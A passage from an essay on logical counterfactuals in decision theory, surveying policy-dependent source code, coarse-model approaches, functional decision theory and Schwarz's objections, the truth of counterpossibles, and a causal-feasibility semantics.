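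Taylor replied that the person should decide whether to dance after the money has arrived, when dancing can't affect whether it arrives. But an agent that always decides this way refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, where it would have done better to commit before the coin toss to paying. Taylor also grants that a nonrealist agent probably needs the chicken rule, which causes problems in Troll Bridge.

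### A different action from a different program

Taylor came to prefer another answer, *policy-dependent source code*. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible series of observations, and source code is one way of computing a policy. The same code can't compute two policies. If the robot had taken Y after seeing that its code was A, it would have had a different policy, and so a different program, B. But then it would have seen that its code was B, not A. This world is consistent, so the robot doesn't have to suppose anything impossible.

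On this account, what the agent observes can depend on what it would do later. If the robot supposes that it takes Y, it must also suppose that its programmers wrote B and that something earlier led them to do so. The advantage is that spurious proofs don't mislead the robot. A proof that A outputs X doesn't affect what the robot expects from taking Y, because in that case it wouldn't be running A. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

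The robot still has to choose a program B, since many programs take Y. Taylor admits that there is no general way to settle this, though the choice makes no difference in most decision problems, and sometimes there is a natural family of programs to consider. B could be a copy of A with one exception that makes it output Y in this situation, but the troll might count that exception as a dumb reason to cross the bridge.

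Demski doubted that an agent would learn to choose well by considering only consistent worlds. Suppose it has found over many rounds that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. A world in which someone built an agent that goes right despite this evidence may be very unlike ours and may have different rewards. Imagine, for each number N, a program that goes right if at least N rounds have passed and it has gone right in at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of these programs exist in worlds with enormous rewards, one of the first ten or so probably does.

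Whenever the real agent has gone right on less than a tenth of the rounds, it can hope to be that lucky program only if it goes right on the current round. It therefore goes right, and never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski acknowledged that this was a loose argument about a theory that Taylor hadn't fully specified.

Taylor answered that it is even stranger to suppose that a program known to maximise money takes the smaller amount. An agent that plans to go right on the hundredth round should expect to discover that it isn't a pure maximiser. She expected the theory to have much in common with EDT, which also treats an action as evidence about what kind of agent took it. Demski found the approach more plausible after this exchange but still thought it would have the same problem.

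### Leaving details out of the model

"A outputs 10" leads to a contradiction only if one's model of the world contains enough information about A to imply that A outputs 5. Some people therefore treat logical counterfactuals as claims about a coarse or incomplete model. On this view, a distant digit of pi is much like a thrown die. Only one result is possible in each case, and we consider others because we lack the measurements to predict the die or the computing time to work out the digit. Someone who already knows the digit can recover the alternatives by ignoring enough of what they know.

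Ordinary logic and probability then work without changes, because the model is consistent. But it is hard to say how much detail the model should contain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the model leaves out the program's text but keeps the fact that both players run it. If the model also leaves out this fact and gives the twin a fixed probability of cooperating, it is just as consistent, but defecting has the higher expected payoff.

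Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT doesn't specify where "the action" begins in a detailed description of a machine. They find the same gap in their own graphical version of UDT, which needs a model coarse enough to represent the agent's whole algorithm as a single variable but provides no method for getting one.

Demski similarly objected that there are so many ways to forget that a rule for choosing among them might be as hard to find as a theory of counterfactuals. A defender replied that such a rule would still be progress, because everything after the forgetting would be consistent. The defender also suggested that social convention partly decides which counterfactuals people accept. Convention may settle what a speaker means, but it doesn't make the two models of the Prisoner's Dilemma equally useful, since twins get 2 each if both use the first model and 1 each if both use the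 second.

### Which computations depend on the agent's?

In *functional decision theory* (FDT), the agent still makes the impossible supposition, and the theory is meant to specify what else changes with it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and the agent should ask which output would be best. If the output were different, anything else that computes the function would change too, including a predictor's accurate model of the agent. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), EDT changes a great deal about the world to fit a supposed action, CDT changes as little as possible, and FDT is somewhere in between.

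Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Newcomb's problem with the *smoking lesion problem*. In this imaginary case, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a hidden lesion makes people want to smoke and gives 99% of them cancer, against 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking were certain proof of the lesion, EDT would value smoking at $11,000 and abstaining at $990,000, so it would recommend abstaining. EDT assigns the same two values to taking two boxes and taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

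FDT recommends taking one box but smoking, because the predictor models the agent's decision and the lesion doesn't. To show that the two cases differ, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent contracts. Before the prediction, the agent would sign a contract to take one box, since signing would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would refuse a contract not to smoke, since signing wouldn't affect the lesion.

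FDT therefore needs a way to determine which parts of the world depend on the agent's function. Soares and Fallenstein tried to represent this dependence with a graph. An ordinary causal graph of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma has a separate variable for each player's action. Their graph adds a variable for the algorithm, with arrows to both actions. To evaluate cooperation, one sets the algorithm's output to "cooperate" and follows the arrows.

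This works when someone has already drawn the right arrows. Now suppose the opponent copies the agent's action 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The opponent isn't a copy of the agent, so a search for copies would miss the connection. The graph needs an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's action, and another from a source of randomness. With these arrows, the payoffs are

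cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

The agent cooperates, but without the arrow from its algorithm, defecting would look better by 1 whatever the opponent is likely to do. Harder cases involve programs that never refer to the agent but whose outputs are related to the agent's, such as other agents that act on a rough model of it. Soares and Fallenstein had no rule for how a change in one mathematical fact should affect others, and weren't sure that a satisfactory general one exists.

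The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, develops this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He complains that they don't explain how to calculate probabilities on the supposition that FDT gives an output it doesn't give. Mathematicians often suppose something impossible in order to refute it, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes would imply that the opaque box is empty and that it also contains a million dollars and a round square.

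Schwarz also doubts that the resulting numbers would be probabilities. The agent presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and these imply that its supposition is false. A classical probability function can't be certain of the axioms and still accept the supposition. One answer is that a bounded agent's probabilities break this rule anyway, since a logical inductor can be nearly certain of the axioms long before it assigns the right probabilities to all their consequences. But which consequences it has right by then depends on the inductor and the stage, so this answer makes the supposition relative to a predictor.

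It is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed. Suppose FDT outputs B in one decision problem and B′ in another. When the agent imagines FDT giving a different output in the first problem, it has to decide whether the output in the second is still B′. If that output may change too, FDT could recommend an action in the first problem because of benefits that come from a different action in the second.

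Schwarz's *Procreation* case shows how far the dependence may reach. An agent knows that having children would make their life miserable, but believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the agent would probably not exist. The agent would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children, although the agent already exists and CDT agents in the same position have better lives.

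A commenter defended FDT by arguing that most of the situations in which it does worse could never arise if the predictions were perfect. For example, nobody would blackmail an agent who was certain to refuse. Schwarz replied that the examples involve reliable but fallible predictors, so an FDT agent may still meet a blackmailer and be ruined for refusing to pay $1. Another defender suggested that a blackmail victim can't tell whether they are real or only imagined by the blackmailer. Schwarz is sure of being real, and sees no argument that the imagined version matters to a rational choice.

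Schwarz also asks why the agent must suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes the other action. This supposition is possible because such agents could exist. Taylor's robot does much the same when it imagines having program B, but it still has to work out which of these agents it would be.

### Can a counterpossible be false?

Philosophers who think that all counterpossibles are trivially true would conclude that FDT's suppositions can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Williamson defends their view of counterpossibles with an example. Someone is asked for 5 + 7 and answers 11. Later they misremember their answer as 13 and claim that if 5 + 7 were 13, they would have got the sum right. The claim seems false because they answered 11, but Williamson argues that it is true. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after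 eleven more such steps, 0 would be 1. So if they gave 0 right answers, they would have given 1.

Philosophers who think some counterpossibles are false can reply that the argument changes the context. In a logic class, people judge "if A, then C" by whether C follows from A, and any conclusion follows from a false sum. In a conversation about a test, they hold fixed what the person wrote and don't work out what the false sum would imply for the rest of arithmetic. The same reply applies to Schwarz's point about the largest prime, since a proof of that kind is meant to derive a contradiction from a supposition.

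The proverb "If wishes were horses, beggars would ride" sounds right if we think about how easy wishing is. If we think about how much horses cost to feed, it sounds better to say that beggars couldn't afford wishes. The facts are the same in both cases, but the context changes which ones we hold fixed. On one theory that admits impossible worlds, the context determines which of those worlds count as most similar to ours.

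Old calculus textbooks contain a more systematic example. To find the slope of x², they add a tiny quantity e to x and calculate

((x + e)² − x²) / e = 2x + e.

They then drop e, which leaves 2x. The division is valid only if e is not zero, but dropping e treats it as zero. Someone could derive any slope from these contradictory assumptions, but people who learned the method agreed on 2x, which is correct. They got useful results from an inconsistent supposition because they had learned which inferences to make. An agent choosing between actions would need a similar way to select inferences, and it can't rely on a conversation to supply the context.

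### Relative but not arbitrary

Some decision problems specify which predictor to use, just as a speed limit specifies speed relative to the road. In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, the utility function refers to the agent's own market, and replacing that market with a stronger predictor changes what the agent gets for exploring. The definition of the utility function determines whose prediction counts, regardless of which predictor the agent prefers.

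A nonrealist can accept this too. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor pays on tails if it calculates that the agent would have paid on heads. A nonrealist can deny that there is a single correct way to calculate this and still agree that this predictor uses a particular method, such as running the agent's program with "heads" as its input. The output of that method is a definite fact that an agent who knows the method can reason about.

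However, specifying the predictor doesn't determine which conditionals the agent should use. In ASP, an agent that has simulated the predictor treats the contents of the box as fixed, while one that reasons from an earlier stage treats them as depending on its choice. The two agents still agree about who the predictor is and how it works.

A recent theory separates the two kinds of relativity. In *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (2026), Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield ask when it is fair to say that someone could have acted differently. They start from an ordinary causal model, in which one can set any variable to any value and calculate the result. Suppose an alarm sounds too late for an operator to abort a process and prevent an accident. In the model, setting "the operator aborts" to true prevents the accident, even though the operator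 could not have aborted in time.

Their theory counts an alternative as available only if the agent could have reached it through a series of permitted steps, given what it could observe and the resources it had. For example, a system might pause only if three of five people approve. No single person could have prevented a loss by pausing it, but three together could have, if each had the resources to approve and could see that approvals were still open. Different people therefore have different alternatives, but the same causal model determines what would follow from each alternative.

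This theory covers possible changes to a causal model, but not the impossible case of a program giving an output it can't give. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that giving an agent more resources never removes an alternative, as long as the extra resources don't make any rule forbid a step it used to allow. In the earlier examples, however, an embedded agent with more computing time can lose an alternative by discovering what it will do. What follows from such an agent's action may also depend on the predictor, and there is no shared causal model that determines it.

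Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and that agents simply invent them. They reply that this doesn't explain how intelligent agents make decisions. People have no trouble taking $10 instead of $5. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may have absurd, subjective beliefs about the alternative, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5, but they still take the $10. A formal agent can have an equally absurd and subjective belief about the $10 that leads it to take the $5 and end up with less money.

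A designer can see the cost by putting different agents into the same problem and comparing what they earn. The agent that takes the $5 can't make this comparison, because it has to use the same conditionals that led it to take the $5 to estimate what another agent would have earned.
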